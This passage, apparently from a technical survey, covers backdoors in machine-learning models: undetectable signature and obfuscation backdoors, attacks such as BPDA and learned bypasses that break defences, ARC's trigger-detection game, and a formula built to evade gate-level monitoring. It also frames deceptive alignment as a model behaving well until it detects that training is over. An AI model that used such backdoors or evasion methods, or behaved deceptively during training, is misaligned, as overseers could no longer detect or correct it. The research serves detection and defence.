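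A chip like this could also limit queries to an obfuscated classifier by refusing to sign more than, say, 10,000 inputs. The chip, rather than the obfuscation, would then give the classifier one of the main protections of a hosted model.

Christiano estimated that iO would slow a program down by a factor of roughly ten billion. A classifier that normally answers in a thousandth of a second would then take about 116 days, too slow for attackers or customers to use. Christiano suggests obfuscating only a small controller and using faster encryption methods for most of the computation. This might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of two, though Christiano also thought 10 or 10,000 plausible.

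### Masked gradients

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call the deliberate kind "obfuscated gradients", but it has little to do with program obfuscation, which hides a program's code while preserving its function. Gradient masking usually changes the model's function, for instance by adding a step with no useful gradient. It doesn't hide the code, and its security isn't based on a hardness assumption.

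Suppose a classifier has one input x, rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and computes the score 3 × (rounded x) − 1. A positive score means "cat". If x is 0.40, the rounded value is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. A tiny change to x doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show a standard attack which way to change x. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient gets 3, so lowering x should lower the score. At x = 0.35, the rounded value is 0.25 and the score is −0.25, so the classifier no longer labels the input "cat".

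Athalye and colleagues generalised this trick into BPDA, the attack used in the trapdoor tests. The attacker runs the real model forwards and uses a smooth approximation of the troublesome step only when computing the gradient. When a defence alters the image at random, they average the gradient over many alterations. When a defence's long chain of computation makes gradients vanish or explode, they rewrite the problem in terms of other variables.

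They then examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training.

Masked gradients also explain an exception to statement 1. When a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the white-box attack has probably got stuck on a bad gradient. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign. They also list one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't, and attacks that fail even with no limit on how much they can change the image. Researchers still use these checks. The 2026 tests with Square, for example, were partly meant to show that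 the classifiers' gradients were sound.

An obfuscated model would show the same warning sign, because gradient attacks would fail on it but Square would still work. Anyone who wants to know how robust it is should therefore test the original network, before obfuscation.

### A secret key in front of the classifier

Some defences transform each image using a secret key before classifying it. The attacker may know everything else, including the classifier's weights. Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind built one such defence, LINAC.

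For each image, LINAC trains a tiny network to output the colour at any given position. A 64-bit key determines the network's random starting weights, and training stops early, so the network reproduces the image only roughly. The classifier receives the tiny network's activations at each position instead of the image, and these activations change with the key. The classifier's accuracy was 93% with the right key. Across 100,000 wrong keys, it averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%.

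They then tried to break their own defence, with changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 82% |
| Transfer from ten LINAC networks with other keys | 76% |
| Transfer from ten networks that reconstruct the image, using BPDA | 51% |
| Transfer from all 23 networks they tried | 37% |
| Learned bypass | 35% |

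In the learned bypass, the attacker freezes the stolen classifier and trains a new front end that turns ordinary images into inputs the classifier can label. The attacker never learns the key or the real transformation. The bypassed classifier had 95% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, and adversarial examples built on it often worked on the real system too. The same method reduced the accuracy of an earlier key-based defence, which scrambles the pixels within small blocks, to 0%.

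Rusu and colleagues don't claim that LINAC is robust. Each new attack lowered the estimate, so 35% is best read as an upper limit. Their attacker also couldn't run the protected system, because running it requires the key. If a company released an obfuscated program containing the key, an attacker could run the real transformation as often as they liked.

Past failures have made researchers wary of defences that only their designers have tested. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 published defences. It predicts that researchers will re-test fewer defences for language models, which cost more to run and take longer to attack. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well against adaptive attacks than image defences were a decade ago. *Position*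 (2025) argues that the field has made slow progress even against attacks that make small changes to images, and that its newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The attack software can also be flawed, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can invalidate the robustness claims based on them. Some developers run adaptive tests. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google attacked its own defences with methods adapted to each one, to avoid relying on obscurity.

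### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

Cryptographers make signatures infeasible to forge, though forgery remains possible in principle. A classifier might be secure in the same sense, with adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find.

Two lines of research connect adversarial examples with computational hardness, but they differ in which problem is hard. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) shows that hardness can hurt the defender. It constructs a classification task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it, but finding it takes too long. An ordinary, non-robust classifier for the same task is easy to learn.

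Such a task is like classifying images with a faint mark in one corner that gives away the label. A learner quickly finds the mark, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change. The label also has a large effect on the image that a tiny change can't erase, but only along secret directions among hundreds, where it is as hard to spot as the layers in the "Gaussian pancakes" of the cosine backdoor. Bubeck and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, cannot feasibly learn the robust classifier. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, are of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the result also follows from the hardness of CLWE, the lattice-related problem behind that backdoor.

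*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes related tasks in which robust classification is possible but not efficient. These results may help explain why trained networks are so fragile, but attackers can still exploit the fragile classifier the defender ends up with.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, turn hardness against the attacker, using the signed inputs mentioned earlier. They start with any classification task and any fragile classifier for it, and change the task so that every genuine input has three parts:

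- the original data, such as an image;
- a short digital signature of the data;
- the public key for checking the signature, written in an error-correcting code so that a reader can recover it even if many bits are wrong.

The new classifier recovers the key, checks the signature, and passes the image to the old classifier if the signature is valid. Otherwise it reports tampering. Each input comes with its own fresh key, so the classifier doesn't need to store one.

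Suppose the encoded key survives up to 1,000 wrong bits, a signature has 512 bits, and changing 50 bits of the image is enough to fool the old classifier. An attacker may change at most 1,000 bits in total. Changing only the signature doesn't change the image's label. If they change the image, they need a new signature, which they can't forge without the private key. They could make up a new key pair, but swapping in its public key would take more than 1,000 changes. An attacker with unlimited computing time could forge the signature and succeed with 562 changes, so adversarial examples exist even though no fast attacker can find them.

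This classifier contains no secret, so an attacker with white-box access does no better than one with queries. Its robustness doesn't depend on any of the four statements about obfuscation. But it needs signed inputs, and ordinary photographs aren't signed. Garg and colleagues also give a version that always outputs a label instead of reporting tampering, but it works only for a specially designed task. They leave open whether anything similar is possible for practical problems such as image classification.

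They also prove a converse. Suppose a computer can efficiently generate examples of some task, and attackers with unlimited computing time do noticeably better than fast ones. Then it is possible to generate logical formulas that have solutions nobody can efficiently find. Robustness of this kind therefore always depends on a hardness assumption, and proving it without one would also settle the P versus NP question.

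Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa give a more natural example. Their honest networks already contain collisions that no fast algorithm can find if lattice problems are hard. However, these collisions are not small input changes that flip a label.

### Robust against everyone except the trainer

The signature backdoor produces a classifier whose adversarial examples only the holder of a private key can find. Suppose an honest training method returns a classifier h that has no adversarial examples within some distance of any input. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to get h̃. Every input to h̃ now has an adversarial example nearby, which is the same input altered to carry a valid signature. But no fast attacker can find one without the private key, even with white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Garg's classifier does the reverse, using signatures to block adversarial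 examples rather than create them.

h̃ is as good as h for someone worried only about outside attackers. But the trainer, or anyone who buys a signature, can change any of h̃'s answers. A customer who hires hackers to attack the model learns only how well it resists people without the key.

The cosine backdoor doesn't give its trainer this privilege, because a cosine network isn't robust against outsiders either.

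### The obstacle to certification

A customer might ask for a certificate that a finished model is robust. Ideally, a fast program would accept every model without adversarial examples and reject every model with them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors make such a program impossible.

Suppose someone invents a training method whose classifiers never have adversarial examples. Such a classifier would have to answer "don't know" on the border between two labels, because inputs there always have a close neighbour with the other label. Now suppose a dishonest trainer uses the method but plants an undetectable backdoor. A program that certifies robustness would have to accept the honest model and reject the backdoored one, so it would detect the backdoor, which no fast program can do. The argument applies to any robust training method for which an undetectable backdoor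 exists.

How strong this obstacle is depends on what the certifier can see:

| Certifier's access | Models affected | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any model, through the signature backdoor | One-way functions exist |
| All weights | Obfuscated networks | One-way functions and efficient iO exist |
| All weights | Ordinary deep networks | No proof known |

A certifier with access to the weights can catch the signature backdoor by rejecting any model that contains a signature checker. White-box undetectability has been proved for cosine networks, but those have no robustness to certify, even without a backdoor. For the one-layer ReLU networks, nobody knows whether outsiders can attack the model as well as the key holder can.

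The obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues are an obstacle, at least in theory. The honest network can be robust even though the key holder can change the backdoored network's output with tiny changes to the input. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no fast certifier can distinguish the two.

So obfuscation may do more for dishonest trainers than for honest defenders.

### Certificates for restricted models

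The impossibility argument applies to certifiers that are right about every model. A certifier that rejects every fragile model, but also some robust ones, can still be fast and reliable.

One such method bounds how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose a network has two layers, and the first stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the second by at most 1.5. The whole network then stretches them by at most a factor of 3. If an input's output is 0.6 and the decision changes at 0, no change to the input smaller than 0.2 can flip the decision. Anyone with the weights can do this calculation, and the result holds no matter who trained the network or what they hid in it.

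A backdoored network can't pass this test. If a trigger of length 0.01 moves the output from 0.6 to −0.6, the output changes by 120 times the length of the trigger. Any correct limit on that factor must then be at least 120, so the certificate for this input covers only changes shorter than 0.005. An honest network that contains an obfuscated circuit would also fail, because the units that imitate logic gates turn tiny differences into large ones. The method doesn't contradict the theorem, because it rejects both the honest obfuscated network and the backdoored one.

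The customer needs the weights, and the trainer has to build the network so that the limit is low. This constrains the network, though Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa cite work in which such limits also improved its quality. A network with this kind of certificate can still contain their backdoor, because the certificate shows only that close inputs have close outputs. The trainer's secret is a way to make distant inputs collide, which the certificate doesn't rule out.

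## Recognising a trigger when it is used

A bank can tolerate a backdoor it can't find in its loan classifier, as long as it recognises the trigger when someone uses it. The bank has to check each application for a trigger and send the few that have one to a human, but it doesn't have to establish whether the classifier contains a backdoor.

The earlier proofs of undetectability don't cover whether a trigger can be recognised when it is used, because in them the inspector has only the model to examine, and not the extra evidence a trigger provides. With the signature backdoor, for instance, an engineer who has found the checker can run it on every application and stop any that carry a valid signature.

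The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, calls the two tasks static and dynamic detection in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, similarly distinguishes methods that clean a model in advance from methods that work on each input as it arrives.

### The game

Christiano and colleagues, working at ARC, define dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender is whoever runs the model. The game uses functions that give yes-or-no answers and come from an agreed class, such as all networks with a certain architecture.

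1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f*. It has to disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the inputs from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin and hands over either f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender has to decide which it is.

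The defender has white-box access to the function and can run it on as many random inputs from D as time allows. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger in this game looks like any other input, because it comes from the same distribution. In the loan example, the attacker would change one random applicant's result and leave nearly everyone else's alone. The backdoors in earlier sections instead let the key holder turn an input of their choice into a trigger.

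### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible. They could take two functions that disagree on a single input, call either one the original, and use that input as the trigger. The defender could not tell from the functions which one was backdoored.

The attacker has to choose the original function f before seeing the trigger, even if the referee draws the trigger at random. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, and the referee draws input 300 as the trigger before the attacker has chosen anything. The attacker picks the function that outputs 1 on input 300 as f, and one that outputs 1 on a random input, say 871, as the backdoored function. The two functions disagree only on inputs 300 and 871.

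If the coin selects the original, the defender might receive the function for 300 and the random input 42. Otherwise they receive the function for 871 and the input 300. In both cases the function's 1 is in a random place, the input is random and unrelated to that place, and the answer is 0, so the defender can only guess which function they have. The attacker put the unusual output, the 1 at input 300, in the original function and removed it to make the backdoored one.

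Now suppose the attacker has to choose first and picks the function for 871. The referee then draws 300. The original outputs 0 on 300, so the backdoored function has to output 1, and only the function for 300 does that. The defender can raise the alarm whenever the answer is 1. This fails only if the referee draws 871, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

### Defenders with unlimited time

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class with VC dimension 10 can produce all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings of some set of ten inputs, but misses at least one labelling of every set of eleven. Indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

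Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with VC dimension d, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. Their full proof gives explicit limits. Some method always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that neither figure ever falls below one half. For d = 10, this gives:

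| Share of inputs that may differ (ε) | Guaranteed chance of winning | Upper limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.5% | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 95.5% |
| 1 in 9 | 50% | 50% |

The defender predicts what the original function would have output on a suspicious input. They label a small random sample of inputs with the function they received, train a new function on that sample, and run it on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh samples. If most of the new functions give an output that differs from the received function's output, they flag the input.

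The samples must be small so that most of them miss the inputs the attacker tampered with. In the first row of the table, the proof uses samples of 2,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes an input on which f and f* disagree is at most 2,000 × 0.0001 = 20%. For samples with no such input, the proof relies on a prediction method from 1994 that is wrong on at most d/m of random inputs, where m is one more than the sample size. Here that is 10/2,001, or about 0.5%.

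Voting limits the effect of contaminated samples. Each sample is contaminated with probability at most 20%, independently of the others, so with r votes the chance that a quarter or more are contaminated is at most e^(−r/200). With 2,000 votes, this is less than 1 in 20,000. Voting helps less with ordinary prediction errors, because all the new functions may get the same difficult input wrong. The proof therefore uses a cruder bound for these errors, which gives a failure rate of about 1% on clean inputs and 2% on triggers, or 1.5% on average.

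The defence depends on the trigger being drawn at random. The prediction method is accurate on average over random inputs, so an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that the method gets wrong.

The upper limit comes from an attacker who exploits the flexibility of the class. When ε is 1 in 100, the attacker takes ten inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives nine of them a probability of 1% each, and labels those nine by tossing coins. In 9% of games, the trigger is one of these nine, and the attacker flips its label and changes nothing else. The labels look random whether or not one was flipped, so the defender can't do better than guess. The defender therefore wins at most 91% + 4.5% = 95.5% of games.

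Detection would be less reliable in practice than the 98.5% winning rate suggests, because half the inputs in the game are triggers and real triggers would probably be much rarer. Most alarms would then be false, as with the trapdoor detector.

ε also has to be tiny for large models. ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a yes-or-no network as small as LeNet5, with 431,000 parameters, the formula guarantees 99% only if f and f* differ on fewer than about one input in 650 million. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, so the method may work better than its guarantee.

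In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require retraining. The defender picks a random function from the neighbourhood of the one received, favouring close neighbours, and raises the alarm if the two disagree on the current input. The neighbourhoods of f and f* overlap so much that, with suitable settings, no function is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be picked from one as from the other. If functions near f rarely get an input wrong, functions near f* can't get it wrong much more often, even though the attacker built f* around that input. The guarantee is only slightly weaker than with retraining. They think this method is more likely to catch real backdoors, partly because the defender could approximate it by adding noise to the weights.

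### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a polynomial-time defender can do. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any confidence below 100%, provided ε is below a bound set by some fixed polynomial.

Every class of functions that is efficiently learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense is also efficiently defendable. In PAC learning, an algorithm uses random labelled examples to find a function that is very likely to be nearly right. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the slow prediction method. For 99% confidence, the proof uses 922 votes, which is a lot of training runs for a large network, but the number doesn't grow with the size of the model.

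Some classes are defendable but not learnable. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are set by independent coin tosses. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that resembles the original. The defender therefore wins by never flagging an input, even though nobody can learn these functions from a reasonable number of examples. Christiano and colleagues prove this for programs that share access to an enormous random table, and conjecture that it holds without the table if one-way functions exist.

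### A trigger that no fast defender can recognise

Polynomial-size circuits can imitate any practical neural network. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of these circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. A fast defender can then do only negligibly better than guessing, even if f and f* disagree on a single input.

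The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which turns a key K and an input x into a bit C_K(x) that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. The function must be puncturable, meaning that the key's owner can make a punctured key that gives the right bit on every input except one. The right bit for that input still looks like a coin toss to someone with the punctured key.

A standard way to build such a function is with a tree of seeds. The key is the seed at the root, and a pseudorandom generator stretches each seed into two new ones, a left and a right. With three-bit inputs, the input 010 means left, right, left, and the seed at the end of that path gives the function's output. To puncture the key at 010, the owner gives out the three seeds at positions 1, 00 and 011. Anyone can use these to compute the seeds for the other seven inputs, but nobody can work out the seed for 010, because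 the generator can't be run backwards.

The attacker first picks a random key K and uses the obfuscated program for C_K as the original function f. After seeing the trigger x*, they write a second program:

- if the input is not x*, compute the answer with the punctured key;
- if the input is x*, output the stored bit 1 − C_K(x*), which is the wrong answer.

They obfuscate this program to get f*. To show that the defender can't tell (f, x) from (f*, x*), the proof introduces a third function, f̃. It is the obfuscated version of the same program with the correct bit stored instead of the wrong one. The proof then gets from one pair to the other in small steps:

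| Step | What changes | Why no fast test notices |
|---|---|---|
| (f, x) to (f, x*) | The trigger replaces the random input | The trigger is also a random input, and the attacker chose f without knowing it |
| (f, x*) to (f̃, x*) | The punctured key and the correct stored bit replace the full key | Both programs compute the same function, so iO hides the difference once they are padded to equal size |
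| (f̃, x*) to (f*, x*) | The wrong stored bit replaces the correct one | The punctured key gives no usable information about which bit is correct |

The last step relies on puncturing. Suppose a fast test could tell f̃ from f*. Then someone with only the punctured key could store a guess at the missing bit, obfuscate the program, and use the test to check the guess. That would contradict the security of the punctured key.

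This doesn't conflict with the theorem about unlimited time, because the evidence of tampering exists but takes too long to find. A defender who could try every possible key would find the one that matches the function on a large sample of inputs, use it to compute the correct answer for the current input, and compare that with the function's output.

The functions in the proof output random-looking bits, so they would be no use as loan classifiers. Useful functions have regularities, which a defender might be able to exploit. The theorem rules out a defence that works for every circuit, but it doesn't rule out one that works for the models people use. It also relies on iO, though ARC suggests that a puncturable function whose punctured key doesn't reveal where the puncture is might replace it.

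### When the attacker can't choose the function

The attacker in this proof writes the backdoored function directly. Someone who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data cannot produce this function, because of Kaneko's theorem about trigger rules that are hard to learn.

Kaneko also tested whether defenders can learn the rules that such an attacker does manage to install, using three published attacks on language models. The triggers in these attacks are a certain sentence structure, a writing style, and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' models followed their trigger rules with 79% to 90% accuracy on new texts. Defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples recognised triggers with 80% to 88% accuracy.

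Getting the examples is harder. In another experiment, a text was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings. The defender had no labelled examples and had to produce them by using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and running the backdoored model to see which ones worked. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than one who received correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many. For ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

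### Checking the depth of a leaf

Retraining uses the suspicious function as a source of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that examines how the function computes its answer. It works for decision trees, which check one input bit at a time and branch on its value until they reach a leaf, where the answer is stored.

The defender runs the tree on the current input and counts how many different bits the tree reads. If the count is too high, they raise the alarm. They don't need any other inputs, and the check takes about as long as running the tree once.

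Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the defender wants 95% confidence. The defender raises the alarm when an input reaches a leaf for which 2^(−depth) is at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which means a depth of 11 or more. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 11 with probability 1/2,048. Even if all 100 leaves were that deep or deeper, random inputs would cause false alarms less than 5% of the time.

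The trigger is also a random input, so in the original tree it almost certainly reaches a leaf at depth 10 or less. Suppose it also reached such a shallow leaf in the backdoored tree. The two paths together would check at most 20 bits, so at least one input in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, would match the trigger on all of those bits and reach the same two leaves. The trees would disagree on every such input. The proof requires ε to be below 0.0005², or one in four million, so the trees would disagree more often than the attacker is allowed. In a valid backdoored tree, the trigger therefore reaches a leaf at depth 11 or more and sets off the alarm.

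A decision tree needs many tests to single out a rare input, and the defender can count them. This argument assumes that the input bits are independent, which is rarely true of real data. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that divide their inputs into regions and give the same output throughout each region.

They call a defence of this kind mechanistic. The obvious way to extend it to logical formulas would be to watch the signals entering each AND or OR gate and raise the alarm if a combination is one that random inputs hardly ever produce. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. Take the original function "x₃ and x₄", and add a backdoor that outputs 1 when the input is 1110. Written plainly, the backdoored formula is

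(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄).

With 31 input bits instead of four, the corresponding first bracket would contain 30 bits, and a random input would make it true about once in a billion times. A defender who watched the gates would notice. But the four-bit formula can also be written as

(((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂) or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

This gives the same answers, and the pattern extends to any number of bits. However long the formula is, each possible combination of signals occurs at each gate for at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. A defender might get round this by rewriting the formula first, but nobody has shown how to do that in general.

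### The gap between trees and circuits

Decision trees are defendable, but general circuits probably aren't. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a class in between is defendable: circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input length. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas. They aren't efficiently learnable if a certain problem related to RSA is hard, so the defence by retraining isn't available. The puncturing proof doesn't carry over directly either, because the obfuscated circuits would themselves have to be shallow.

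A neural network with a fixed number of layers can be rewritten as a shallow circuit of this kind, so an efficient defence for shallow circuits would also cover such networks, at least for random triggers. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an answer to whether such a defence exists.

A LessWrong post, *Safe Distillation with a Powerful Untrusted AI*, changes the rules of the game by giving the defender query access to the original function before deployment, and help from an AI that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The defender collects the original function's outputs on n³ random inputs, and the AI has to prove how many functions in the class match all of them. Whenever a new input arrives, the AI has to prove that nearly all of these matching functions agree with the deployed model on it, and the defender flags the input if the proof fails. Interactive proofs let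 the defender check such claims quickly without trusting the AI.

This method catches random triggers even in polynomial-size circuits. It avoids the impossibility theorem because the AI does work that no polynomial-time defender could do alone. This work is also the method's main weakness, since no real system could count so many functions. The post lists other limitations, including that the AI has to take part every time the model is used.

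### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

ARC's interest in backdoors comes from a different worry. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. No outsider plants anything in this case, but the resulting model would resemble a backdoored one:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function f | A model that behaves well everywhere |
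| Backdoored function f* | A model that behaves well unless there are signs that training is over |
| Trigger x* | An input that contains such signs |
| Distribution D | The training data |
| Attacker | The training process |

The guarantee proven in the theorem about unlimited time beats guessing only when ε is below 1/(30d). ARC argues that ε would have to be small compared with 1/d, because otherwise the bad behaviour would show up in training, which would remove it. For example, if a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion examples and misbehaved on one input in a million, it would misbehave about 1,000 times during training. But this argument only pushes ε down to about 1/d, which is still about 30 times too large for the guarantee to be useful.

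Christiano and colleagues have more basic doubts about their own analogy. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was still in training, so it would not be random. The defence by retraining works only because the new functions are unlikely to get a random trigger wrong. Retraining could also recreate the problem. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training new models on its answers might produce more of them, and they could all misbehave on the same input, in which case a vote among them would not correct the error.

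Drawing a random function from the neighbourhood of the model may have a similar flaw. ARC worries that methods which favour simpler or more typical models could favour deceptive ones, because strategic reasoning is so general. It has more hope for mechanistic defences. A model that checks whether it is in training needs some internal mechanism to do it, and this mechanism might respond differently to a trigger than to most inputs. So far, though, the main example of such a defence is for decision trees.

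The impossibility theorem applies only loosely to trained networks, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. But trained networks are hard enough to understand that ARC treats informal obfuscation as a real obstacle.

### Watching the model being trained

The impossibility proof also suggests a defence. A defender who had the original key K could recognise the trigger immediately by computing C_K(x) for each input and comparing it with the model's answer. The key is information about how the attacker made the function, and the corresponding information for a trained model is its training data and the record of how its weights changed. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this might be enough to recognise a trigger despite any obfuscation. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, recommends examining the model during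 training to see when the backdoor appears.

ARC has proposed versions of the game that would test this idea. One would let the defender see every step of the attacker's computation. Another would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This would be closer to the case of a model whose trigger is convincing evidence that it is no longer in training.

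*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC staff member, makes watching the training process central to the plan because of iO. If someone could obfuscate a finished network, analysing its weights would be hopeless in the worst case, so the researchers want to record each new structure as training adds it. According to the account, they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into better predictions of a model's behaviour.

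The same account is pessimistic about mechanistic anomaly detection, the broader project of noticing when a model produces a good-looking answer for an unusual reason. Nobody has turned that aim into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set the project aside while it studies why models perform well. One difficulty is that a detector would have to distinguish triggers from harmless inputs that are also unlike anything in the training data.

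Access to training helps a developer who is worried about their own model. It helps the bank less, because the bank would have to get the training record from the company it suspects.

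## Removing a secret without finding it

A client who can't find a backdoor in a model, or recognise its trigger, may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that for some tasks a client can turn any sufficiently accurate model into a safe one without checking it for backdoors. The method uses an idea from the 1980s called random self-reducibility. The client gives the model random inputs related to the one they care about, rather than that input itself, and works out the answer from the outputs.

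### Correcting a faulty adding machine

Their example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, which means that it gives only the remainder after division by n. If n is 100, it keeps the last two digits, so 58 + 67 gives 25. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A client who wants x + y picks a random number u and computes

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The two u's cancel. If u is 91, the program should get 49 for 58 + 91, 76 for 67 − 91, and 25 for 49 + 76. The result is right if these three answers are right, even if the program gets 58 + 67 wrong when given it directly.

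One corrected answer is less reliable than the original program. All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so the corrected answer can be wrong about 39% of the time. But each new u gives a fresh chance of success, whereas asking P the original question again only gives the same wrong answer. The client can therefore repeat the procedure and take the majority. For large n, and in the worst case where all the wrong answers agree, the error falls like this:

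| Repetitions | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 11 | 22% |
| 101 | 1% |
| 1,001 | Less than one in a trillion |

A dishonest trainer would choose where the errors fall. They could make P wrong whenever the first number is 58, which affects only 1% of inputs if n is 100. P(58, +, u) is then wrong for every u, so repetition doesn't help.

The client can avoid this by splitting both numbers at random, for instance 58 into 31 + 27 and 67 into 12 + 55. They ask P for 31 + 12 and 27 + 55, then add the answers, 43 and 82, to get 25. Each question, taken alone, is a random pair of numbers, so the chance that P gets it wrong is at most 15%, wherever the trainer put the errors. The chance that either answer is wrong is therefore at most 30%. The client has to do the last addition without P, because the trainer could have targeted pairs that add up to 25.

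### What counts as removal

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define secure mitigation by comparing the result with a fixed collection of clean models. The defender specifies a probability distribution over clean models that depends on the task but not on the supplied model f. A mitigation method can query f and may also use correctly labelled examples. It is secure if two things hold for every f with an error of at most ε₀:

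- the probability distribution of the method's output is essentially the same as that of the clean models;
- the output has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

So the client gets essentially the same result whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. The strictest definition of "essentially the same" allows only a negligible statistical distance. A weaker definition, for models that output a number, requires each answer to be within a set tolerance of the clean answer.

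The client can measure f's error on test examples, so they don't have to trust the supplier about f. They still have to assume something about the task, such as that the right answers nearly follow a linear formula. The cleaned model can still make mistakes, but the supplier has almost no influence over which inputs cause them.

Mitigation must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the client could discard f and train a replacement. Global mitigation produces a whole clean model, while local mitigation produces only the clean model's output on one input, which can take far fewer resources. The attacker may choose that input, whereas in the detection game of the previous section a referee drew the input at random.

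### Tasks with a simple formula

The global method works when the inputs are lists of +1s and −1s and the right answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of the inputs. For example, the majority of three votes is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least τ, which here is ½. If the supplied model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², or about 0.007, each of its weights is within τ/3, or 0.17, of the true one. The four real terms then have weights of size at least 0.33 in the supplied model, and all other terms have weights of size at most 0.17. The client finds the large terms by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm from 1989, then estimates new weights for them from correctly labelled examples. A backdoor can't change which terms are large, and the weights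 no longer come from the supplier.

This works for decision trees with n input variables and depth at most log n. The standard way to learn such trees from examples takes about n^(log n) steps, while mitigation takes polynomial time. But the supplied model has to be extremely accurate. For a tree of depth 10 with 1,024 input variables, the theorem allows the model to be wrong on at most one input in about 38 million. The client would need tens of millions of labelled examples just to check that.

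For linear formulas, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a local method. The client picks two random points on a straight line through the input x*, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the answers back to x*. Suppose the points are 4 and 6 units from x*, on the same side, and the answers are 11 and 15. The answer rises by 2 per unit, so it should be 3 at x*, whatever the model outputs there. The client repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results.

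The two points lie on the same line, but each must be evenly distributed over the whole region of possible inputs. The second point therefore should not be picked evenly along the line. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius, so a point picked evenly along a radius would usually be much too close to the centre. The trainer could have put errors near the centre with little effect on the model's overall accuracy.

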